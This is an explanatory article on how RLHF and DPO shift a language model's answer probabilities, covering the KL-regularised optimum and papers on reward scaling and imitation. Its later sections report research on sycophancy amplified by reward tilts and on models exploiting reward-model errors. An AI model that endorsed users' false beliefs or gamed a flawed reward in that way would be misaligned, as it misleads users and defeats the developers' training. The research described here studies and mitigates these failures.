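# How Preference Training Changes What a Language Model Is Likely to Say

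## What are a base policy, imitation training and preference training?

Preference training is a family of methods that adjust a language model using judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers first train a network to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then usually train it on examples of good answers, and then use preference training. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a sequence that many later developers adopted. The team trained GPT-3 on answers written by human labellers, trained a second network on human comparisons to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning to make the model's answers score higher.

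Each of these steps moves probability from some answers to others, so this section starts with how a language model assigns a probability to an answer.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the training that follows pretraining, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

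π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁ is the answer's first token and π is the model. The model is treated as a "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the answer is "It is Paris", which is three tokens long. A real answer also includes a token that marks its end, but this example omits it. The table gives invented probabilities before and after a round of training.

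| Token | Before | After | Log of after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.470 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.118 |
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 0.648 | 0.588 |

The last column shows the log ratio, the basic measure of change in this subject. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the earlier one. A positive log ratio means the answer became more likely. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means the probability doubled and −0.69 means it halved. The token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole answer, so they show which tokens account for the change. Here, nearly all of it came from the opening word. Training made the model more likely to answer in a full sentence but did not make it more confident about Paris.

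Logarithms also keep the numbers within a range that a computer can easily store. If every token of a 500-token answer had probability 0.5, the whole answer would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, too small for an ordinary 32-bit number to hold. The natural logarithm of that probability is about −347.

### Which model is the base?

The base policy is the model before the training in question. Developers train current models in several stages, so which model counts as the base policy depends on the stage being discussed. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along with the finished model. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages below for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

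| Stage | Training material | Starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Nothing |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, with extra maths, code and question answering | Pretrained model |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, including many long documents | Midtrained model |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.3 million example answers with reasoning | Olmo 3 Base, the result of the stages above |
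| Preference training (DPO, explained below) | 150,000 preference pairs | SFT model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | DPO model |

The reinforcement learning stage relies mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares a mathematical result with a known one, runs code against tests, or verifies that an answer obeys a stated constraint. For general chat, another language model scores the answer.

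The Olmo 3 "Instruct" model, which answers without written-out reasoning, starts its own SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, so it has had two rounds of imitation training before preference training begins. The "RL-Zero" models skip SFT and preference pairs and go straight from Olmo 3 Base to reinforcement learning.

Whether an answer became "more likely relative to the base" can therefore depend on which model is the base. Say an answer has probability 0.001 under the pretrained model, 0.02 after SFT and 0.01 after preference training. Preference training halved its probability relative to the SFT model, a log ratio of −0.69, but the answer is still ten times as likely as under the pretrained model, a log ratio of +2.30. The InstructGPT team compared its final models with both the SFT model and the original GPT-3.

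Even Olmo 3 Base was trained on example answers. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later training.

The reference policy is a fixed copy of the model that the training objective compares the current model against. In preference training, it is usually the SFT model. Some objectives have no reference policy. The Olmo team dropped the usual penalty for distance from a reference in its reinforcement learning stage because this allowed larger changes and, in the team's experience, did not destabilise training. Measuring how far that stage moved the model therefore requires choosing an earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

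### Imitation training

Imitation training raises the probability of given example answers. For language models this means supervised fine-tuning, and the method is maximum likelihood: adjust the network's parameters so that the examples become as probable as possible. In practice one minimises the negative logarithm of their probability, averaged over the dataset. For a single example,

SFT loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

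If "It is Paris" were the example answer, the loss would fall from 1.02 to 0.43 between the two columns of the earlier table.

The examples can come from people or from other models. Labellers wrote InstructGPT's examples, while much of the Olmo 3 Think data consists of answers from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In both cases, the formula includes no bad answers. Other answers lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one, and the formula does not specify which ones should.

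### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the rejected one. Labellers sometimes record how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly uses only which answer they chose.

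Developers can also create a preference pair without anyone comparing the two answers. For example, they can ask a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected for the constrained prompt. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model is generally better.

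To turn comparisons into something a network can learn from, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

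This simplifies how people judge. Zhao (2026) defends it as a tractable approximation in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Zhao also points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. So comparisons show which of two answers is better and roughly by how much, but not whether either is good.

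A reward model is a network that estimates r. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method of adding a layer to the SFT model that outputs a single number instead of a distribution over tokens. Training then maximizes the probability of the observed winners under Bradley-Terry.

Reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is 0.13 when the network scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower. The language model itself does not change until a later step.

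### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning now changes the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, while a penalty holds it near the reference policy. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The E stands for an average over prompts and over answers sampled from the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and π_ref is the reference policy. Beta (β) sets the weight of the penalty. As Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of the same book, shows by expanding the term, this divergence is simply the average log ratio of the answers that the trained model produces:

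KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y sampled from π

If an answer becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, its log ratio is 2.3. Each time the model produces that answer, it loses 0.23 points of reward if β is 0.1, and 2.3 points if β is 1. A smaller β therefore allows larger changes in probability.

Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited set of answers. They say the penalty also preserves variety by preventing the language model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution, a reweighted copy of the reference policy, which shows how much probability each answer should gain or lose.

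### KL divergence has a direction

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over samples from P, of the log of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. Swapping P and Q inverts the ratio and draws the samples from Q, which generally gives a different number. The difference matters most when a distribution has more than one peak.

A prompt might have five possible answers, ordered from very brief to very long. A target distribution has two peaks, with probability 0.485 on each of the briefest and longest answers and 0.01 on each of the three in between. A distribution that cannot have two separate peaks can only approximate this target. It could spread its probability evenly over the five answers, or it could put 0.96 on the briefest and 0.01 on each of the others.

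| Candidate | KL(target ‖ candidate) | KL(candidate ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Single peak | 1.55 | 0.62 |

When the samples come from the target, the even spread fits better. Almost half of those samples are very long answers, to which the single-peaked candidate gives almost no probability, so each one adds a large log ratio. This direction favours covering every peak, even if that means giving probability to the poor answers in between. When the samples come from the candidate, the single-peaked candidate fits better. It almost never produces an answer that is unlikely under the target, and the peak it misses barely affects the average. The even spread produces middling answers 60% of the time, and the target gives those hardly any probability.

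A distribution flexible enough to reproduce both peaks would reach a divergence of zero in either direction. Minimizing the two directions gives different results only when an exact match is impossible, or when another goal, such as maximizing a reward, conflicts with matching.

Imitation training uses the covering direction. Its samples come from the dataset, and minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising KL(data ‖ model), because the two differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The RLHF penalty uses the other direction, with samples from the trained model. This penalty can be small even when the trained model stops giving answers that were common under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability equally between two kinds of answer, and the trained model drops one kind entirely but keeps the relative probabilities within the other.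 Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only log 2, or about 0.69, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that, under the RLHF objective, beta times an answer's log ratio can stand in for its reward. They put that quantity into the reward-model loss:

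DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected ] )

The log ratios compare the model in training with the reference policy, and the expression in square brackets is the margin. The two models are usually identical when training starts, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the probability of the chosen answer from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers that of the rejected answer from 0.04 to 0.01. The log ratios are 0.41 and −1.39, and the margin is 1.79. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.61. The rejected answer was more likely at the start, but the loss depends only on how much the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen relative to the reference policy.

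Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference policy when it is available. Otherwise, they create one by imitation training on the chosen answers. The choice of reference policy affects every log ratio that DPO computes.

Here β multiplies the margin instead of a penalty. An 88% confidence in the chosen answer requires a margin of 20 when β is 0.1 but only 2 when β is 1, so a small β still goes with large changes. Values of β can't be compared directly between recipes, though. The Olmo team set β to 5, but its version of the loss first divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that equals 0.005 per unit of the ordinary log ratio.

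### Whose answers does the model learn from?

Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from people, another model, or an older version of the same model. They distinguish this from whether training is online or offline, which depends on whether new data keep arriving or the dataset is fixed. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the same family of models.

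Standard RLHF is on-policy because it samples new answers from the model during training. DPO typically uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which become off-policy as training changes the model, even if the SFT model generated them. The Olmo 3 Think pairs were off-policy from the start because Qwen models generated them. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers but isn't always strictly on-policy, because generation and training run in parallel and an answer may come from a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

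An off-policy pair can contain two answers that the model would almost never have given. DPO will still widen the margin between them, but the loss does not determine what happens to the answers the model does give, or even whether the chosen answer becomes more likely. To find out which answers gain or lose probability, and whether the outcome differs from what plain imitation of the chosen answers would have produced, one has to measure the change from a stated checkpoint, using answers from a stated source.

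## Which answers does preference training aim to make more likely, and by how much?

For a given prompt, reward and reference policy, the RLHF objective has exactly one best distribution over answers. A short formula gives it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer starts from its probability under the reference policy. The exponential factor gives more weight to answers with higher rewards, and a smaller β strengthens this effect. The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

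### Deriving the optimum

The proof is a rearrangement of the objective, and this version follows *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The KL divergence is an average log ratio over the model's own answers, so both parts of the objective fit under one average:

E[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

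Now take −β outside, and move the reward inside the logarithm by writing r(y)/β as log exp( r(y)/β ):

−β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ) ) ]

The lower part of that fraction is not a probability distribution, because its values add up to Z instead of 1. By the definition of π*, it equals Z × π*(y). Substituting this and separating out the Z gives

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, where its value is β log Z.

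Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint (here, that the probabilities sum to one). The derivation shows that, at the optimum, an answer's reward minus its penalty (β times its log ratio) is the same for every answer. If this difference were larger for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the objective.

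### Which answers gain

Taking the logarithm of the formula gives the log ratio at the optimum:

log ratio of y = r(y)/β − log Z

An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold depends on the other answers the reference policy might have given. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with the rewards and reference probabilities below.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Log ratio | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Log ratio |
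|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.287 | −0.55 | 0.091 | −1.70 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.469 | +0.45 | 0.405 | +0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | 0.032 | −1.55 | 0.004 | −3.70 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.212 | +1.45 | 0.499 | +2.30 |

At β = 1, Z is 0.50e¹ + 0.30e² + 0.15e⁰ + 0.05e³, or about 4.73, so the threshold is log 4.73, or 1.55. Answer A's reward of 1 is below the threshold, so its probability drops from 0.50 to 0.287 even though its reward is positive. The average reward rises from 1.25 to 1.86, at a KL divergence of 0.31 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). At β = 0.5, the threshold is 1.85, the average reward is 2.40, and the KL divergence is 1.10 nats.

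As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between rewards matter, so it makes no difference whether a reward is positive or negative. An answer with an above-average reward can still become less likely, because the threshold it must exceed to become more likely always lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest reward available. The threshold rises towards the highest reward as β shrinks. At β = 0.25 it is 2.28. Answer B's reward is well above the original average of 1.25, but its probability falls to 0.099, a third of its reference probability, because D now has about 90% of the total.

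For two answers to the same prompt, the difference between their log ratios is (r₁ − r₂)/β, because log Z cancels. This difference is the margin that DPO trains. If A is the chosen answer in a preference pair and C is the rejected one, the margin at β = 1 has the correct value of 1, but both answers are less likely than before. So a chosen answer can lose probability even at the exact optimum, separately from the falls that DPO's training dynamics cause.

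The same cancellation shows how strongly the objective amplifies a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the two rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e, about 2.7, which is also the odds that a rater prefers the first. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the two answers were comparably likely before training, the model at this second optimum almost always gives the first rather than the second, even though raters prefer it only 73% of the time.

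### The reference policy as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior probability is proportional to a prior probability times the strength of the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the distribution of the original model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

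We can also reach the target distribution by discarding samples, without changing the network. We draw an answer from the reference policy in the table and keep it with probability exp( (r − 3)/β ), where 3 is the highest reward. At β = 1, we keep every D, 37% of the Bs, 14% of the As and 5% of the Cs. This is about 24% of all draws, and the answers we keep have exactly the probabilities in the β = 1 column. Training aims to produce answers with these probabilities directly, without throwing most of them away.

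Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why there is a KL penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. They argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should represent a range of possible texts and how likely each one is. They add that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

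Critics reply that this treats a modelling choice as a principle. A system whose job is to make decisions should usually give the answer that looks best, rather than choose randomly among good ones. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze gains nothing if the system picks at random among the ten shortest. When variety is useful, as when someone wants ten different drafts, the reward can include it by scoring each draft on what it adds to the earlier ones. These critics see staying near a model of web text as a practical way to keep the model exploring and the reward model accurate.

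Defenders of the prior point out that nobody has a perfect reward. Human text already contains a good deal of knowledge and reflects many human standards, so a reward model that only has to adjust it needs to be reliable only on roughly similar text. Some developers also want a predictor, a system that reports what is likely to be true or likely to follow, and for them closeness to the data is the goal. Both sides accept the same formula, so mathematics can't settle the disagreement, which depends on how far one trusts the reward and whether one wants a decision-maker or a predictor. The case for the prior looks stronger while rewards are learned from limited human comparisons, but the penalty protects less against errors in the reward than it may seem to, as the discussion of rare answers below shows.

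Korbak and colleagues also conceded that their account did not explain a regularity in RLHF experiments, where average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A simple case of the formula produces it. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by exp(r/β) slides that curve upwards by σ²/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β leaves

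gain in average reward = σ × √( 2 × KL )

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in their model, where true rewards have this bell-shaped distribution, no policy can gain more than that for a given KL divergence. The number of human comparisons also limits the gain, and this limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Once a policy reaches this limit, moving further from the reference policy can raise the learned reward but not the true one. Their formula fitted experiments with R² between 97% and 99%, although the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

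### How a whole behaviour shifts

Most questions about a trained model concern a type of behaviour, such as apologising or agreeing with the user, and many different answers can show it. Let g(y) be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and write w(y) for exp( r(y)/β ). Under the optimum, the share of answers showing the behaviour is the reference average of g × w, divided by Z. And Z is itself the reference average of w. Subtracting the old share therefore gives

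change in share = ( E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w] ) / Z = Cov( g, w ) / Z

All averages are over answers from the reference policy. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur with high values of exp(r/β) among the answers the model already gives.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to explain why preference training often makes models more sycophantic, meaning readier to endorse a user's false belief. (They define β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation. The formulas here keep β as the weight of the penalty.) For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, they rewrite the change as

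p₁ × p₀ × ( m₁ − m₀ ) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of reference answers with and without the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) in each group. When β is large, so that the model moves only a little, the direction depends simply on which group has the higher average reward. With stronger optimisation the exponential gives more and more weight to the best-scoring answers in each group, and the direction can reverse.

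The four-answer example shows such a reversal. Suppose A and D endorse the user's mistake while B and C correct it. The reference policy endorses the mistake 55% of the time. Endorsing answers have a slightly lower average reward than correcting ones (1.18 against 1.33), and at β = 1 their share falls to 50%. At β = 0.5, however, it rises to 59%, because the rare endorsing answer D has the highest reward and the smaller penalty lets its probability grow enough to raise the total. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would have wrongly predicted that endorsement would fall at β = 0.5 too.

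Optimisation can amplify a tilt in the reward towards agreeing with the user, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the raters. If human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between answers that agree and answers that correct equals the average log odds with which raters favour the agreeing answer. Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without creating this tilt, because a few overwhelming losses for agreeing answers can cancel many narrow wins. They also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

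To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and either added a user's wrong belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the reward models favoured the correction on the rest. The proportion was similar across the reward models. Some of the difference in reward may reflect style, because the instructions could also have changed the answers' length or warmth, and the experiment did not control for either.

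In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This outcome was nearly guaranteed mathematically, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It is more informative that the tilt, measured on answers a different model was instructed to write, carried over to answers the tested model gave without such instructions. The team also compared an SFT model with the same model after further training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the PPO version more sycophantic. That result is consistent with the account, but it comes from one pair of models, and other features of the training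 could have contributed.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user's belief is false. The amount is β log( m₁/m₀ ), or zero if that is negative. In the example with β = 0.5, the amount is 0.083, which lowers the share of endorsing answers from 59% back to the original 55%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the corrected policy is closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. The correction stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the base policy. They did not test it, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling with a similar penalty. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example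 by endorsing a false claim through selective framing.

### Rare answers

Because the formula multiplies reference probabilities, an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Zhao notes that the KL penalty makes it impossible to give such an answer any probability, since the log ratio would be infinite. This seldom matters in practice, because language models ordinarily give every token some probability, however small, so almost any text is possible. The size of the KL penalty for making a very rare answer common matters more.

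Call the rare event E. It might be one answer or a whole class of them. Say it has probability q under the reference policy and α under the trained model. The KL divergence then splits into four parts:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = α log( α/q ) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − q) ) + α × (KL within E) + (1 − α) × (KL outside E)

The last two parts measure changes in the relative probabilities of answers inside the event and outside it. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if training leaves those relative probabilities alone. So the first two parts are the least that the change can cost. For an event that goes from one in a million to one half, they come to

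0.5 × log( 0.5/0.000001 ) + 0.5 × log( 0.5/0.999999 ) = 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats

Raising the event's probability from one in a million to one half produces a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.62 points of reward. If all other answers have the same reward, the event reaches a probability of one half at the optimum when its reward is higher by β × log 999,999, or 1.38 points. Under Bradley-Terry, that corresponds to raters preferring it 80% of the time. With β at 1, the required advantage would be 13.8 points, a preference too lopsided for any realistic set of comparisons to establish.

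Raising the same event to only 1% requires even less KL divergence, about 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence as α log(α/q) for an output that a model produces a small fraction α of the time. The paper shows that average reward can rise without limit while the model stays almost identical to the reference policy, if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. The model can then produce an answer with reward t about c/t of the time, which adds roughly c to the average reward, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. If the extreme rewards are errors, the answers are no better than before.

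This result shows what can happen, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of it in the two open reward models they examined. On ordinary generated text, the rewards from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly bell-shaped. They also searched for token sequences that this model would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable under the base policy that giving it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty works well against such gibberish, but less well against bad answers that are fluent and merely uncommon.

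Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse such a case in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The base policy gives a bad output with small probability ε, and a flawed reward scores bad outputs higher than good ones by γ. At the optimum, at least half of outputs are bad if β is no larger than γ / log( (1 − ε)/ε ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, this threshold is about 0.145. Yet the flawed reward looks accurate on the base policy's own outputs, with a mean squared error of only 0.004 if the true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones.

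Preference training can make a rare behaviour common. Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p₁ × p₀ is close to zero when the base policy almost never endorses a false belief, and infer that amplification then nearly disappears. This is right for moderate differences in reward, but when the difference is large, the other factor, (m₁ − m₀)/Z, can grow to nearly 1/p₁ and cancel the first.

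Checking more of the base policy's outputs is a slow way to find errors in the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that it takes on the order of 1/ε times as many expert labels as a better-chosen sample if the bad outputs take many forms and each has to be found separately. They propose having experts label outputs that the model might favour after training, and using those labels to correct the reward before training starts. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, this reduced the exploitation of reward errors, while the same correction based on the base policy's outputs did not.

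### What training reaches

No one trains a language model by computing π*, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. Zhao describes the whole result as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective. PPO only approximates the optimum, through many small updates to the network's parameters. Fan notes that practical algorithms optimise substitutes for the exact objective and may not reach its solution. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training does reach it, and call this a simplification.

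The derivation shows that a policy's objective falls short of the best possible value by β × KL( π ‖ π* ). In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the best value is 1.85 and the untrained reference policy scores 1.25. A model that learned the right proportions among A, B and C but never gave D would score 1.50, achieving less than half of the available improvement.

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only the answers it samples, so it can easily miss a rare one. It is unlikely to miss D, which comes up once in 20 draws, but a run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million answer. The optimum may give that answer a probability of one half even though training never directly reinforces it. Practical training therefore often changes the probabilities of very rare answers less than the formula would, which can be good or bad. But rare answers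 don't reliably stay rare, because a network uses the same parameters for all its answers. Reinforcing a fairly common answer can also raise the probability of a rare one that resembles it, and once a behaviour becomes slightly more common, later rounds have more examples of it to reinforce.

Because its parameters are shared, the network may also be unable to represent π*. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may fail to capture what people want, or the model may fail to approximate the target. More computation or a better algorithm can help the model approximate the target, but if the reward is wrong, getting closer to the optimum makes the answers worse.

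For some recipes, the formula gives no useful target. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, so β is effectively zero, and any distribution that produces only the highest-scoring answers is optimal. The finished Olmo 3 model is far from that extreme. Its answer probabilities depend on the learning rate, the limits on each update and when training stopped, none of which are in the formula.

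## Is preference training imitation in another form?

Imitation training and preference training both learn from answers that somebody judged to be good, but two papers claim a closer relation. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2025) derives RLHF as a way of imitating the chosen answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that RLHF can end at the same policy as a direct maximum likelihood fit to the preference data. However, a model that imitates the winning answers learns different probabilities from one that imitates the raters' choices, even when there are only two possible answers.

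### Reward learning as imitation

Xiao and colleagues begin with a policy built from a reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Researchers call this an energy-based model. It is the RLHF optimum at β = 1, except that r has to be learned.

They learn it by imitation, looking for the reward under which π_r makes the chosen answers as probable as possible. This is the SFT loss applied to π_r. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula, and dropping the term log π_ref(chosen) because r does not affect it, leaves

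loss = −r(chosen) + log Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) )

The sum runs over every possible answer. Minimising the first term raises the reward of the chosen answer. Minimising the second term lowers the reward of every answer, especially those that π_r currently makes most likely.

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the reference policy inside it with an even mix of two answers, half on the chosen one and half on the rejected one. The sum now has two terms, and apart from a constant the loss becomes

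loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model. On this reading, training a reward model already means imitating the chosen answers.

Sampling from π_r would still be impractical because Z is unknown. Xiao and colleagues treat the reinforcement learning stage as distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of another. An ordinary language model learns to match π_r by minimising KL( model ‖ π_r ), which is equivalent to maximising the RLHF objective. They conclude that RLHF with β = 1 fits an energy-based model to the chosen answers and then distils it, so the final policy matches the distribution of chosen answers.

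### One pair in place of every answer

The argument depends on replacing the reference policy with the two-answer mix. Xiao and colleagues say this "simplifies the above expression and yields RLHF in practice", but it also changes what the loss measures. The full sum compares the chosen answer with everything the reference policy might produce, while the mix compares it with only one other answer. The loss then measures only how well the reward predicts which of the two the rater picked, and how often the reference policy produces either answer no longer matters. The distillation step then goes back to the full reference policy.

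Xiao and colleagues describe the replacement as a sampling approximation. If both answers came from the reference policy, averaging exp(r) over them is a normal way to estimate this kind of sum. But two samples are very few, and one of them is always the chosen answer. Collecting more pairs doesn't fix this, because each pair gives a separate two-answer estimate. Only more answers to the same prompt would make the estimate accurate. The sampling justification doesn't apply to off-policy datasets such as the Olmo 3 Think pairs, because neither answer is a sample from the reference policy.

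Without the replacement, the procedure is consistent, but it isn't RLHF. A flexible enough energy-based model would fit the chosen answers exactly. Its reward for each answer would equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability among the chosen answers to its probability under the reference policy. Distilling that reward at β = 1 would then reproduce the distribution of chosen answers, which SFT on those answers aims to do in one step. Making the replacement gives the reward model that RLHF uses, but then π_r isn't guaranteed to match the distribution of chosen answers.

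The conclusion also requires β = 1. With a smaller β, the final policy would be more concentrated than the distribution of chosen answers, even if π_r matched that distribution exactly.

### When RLHF and direct likelihood training coincide

Swamy and colleagues compare RLHF with direct methods such as DPO. In their theorems, they assume that every reward function the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy the language model can represent, and vice versa. A policy defines a reward function if the log probability it assigns to an answer is used as that answer's score.

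The simplest theorem assumes that training has no reference policy and instead rewards the model for entropy (variety in its answers). Suppose one team fits a reward model to the preference pairs, and another fits a policy directly, using its log probabilities as rewards in the same Bradley-Terry loss. Both teams search the same set of functions for the one that best predicts the raters' choices, so they find the same function. The first team then runs reinforcement learning, where the reward for each answer is its log probability under the second team's policy. The policy that maximizes this reward plus entropy is the second team's policy, so reinforcement learning produces the same result as the direct fit.

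A second theorem adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same solution, under the further assumption that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies. Both results hold for any number of preference pairs, however well those pairs cover the possible answers, but they require exact optimisation.

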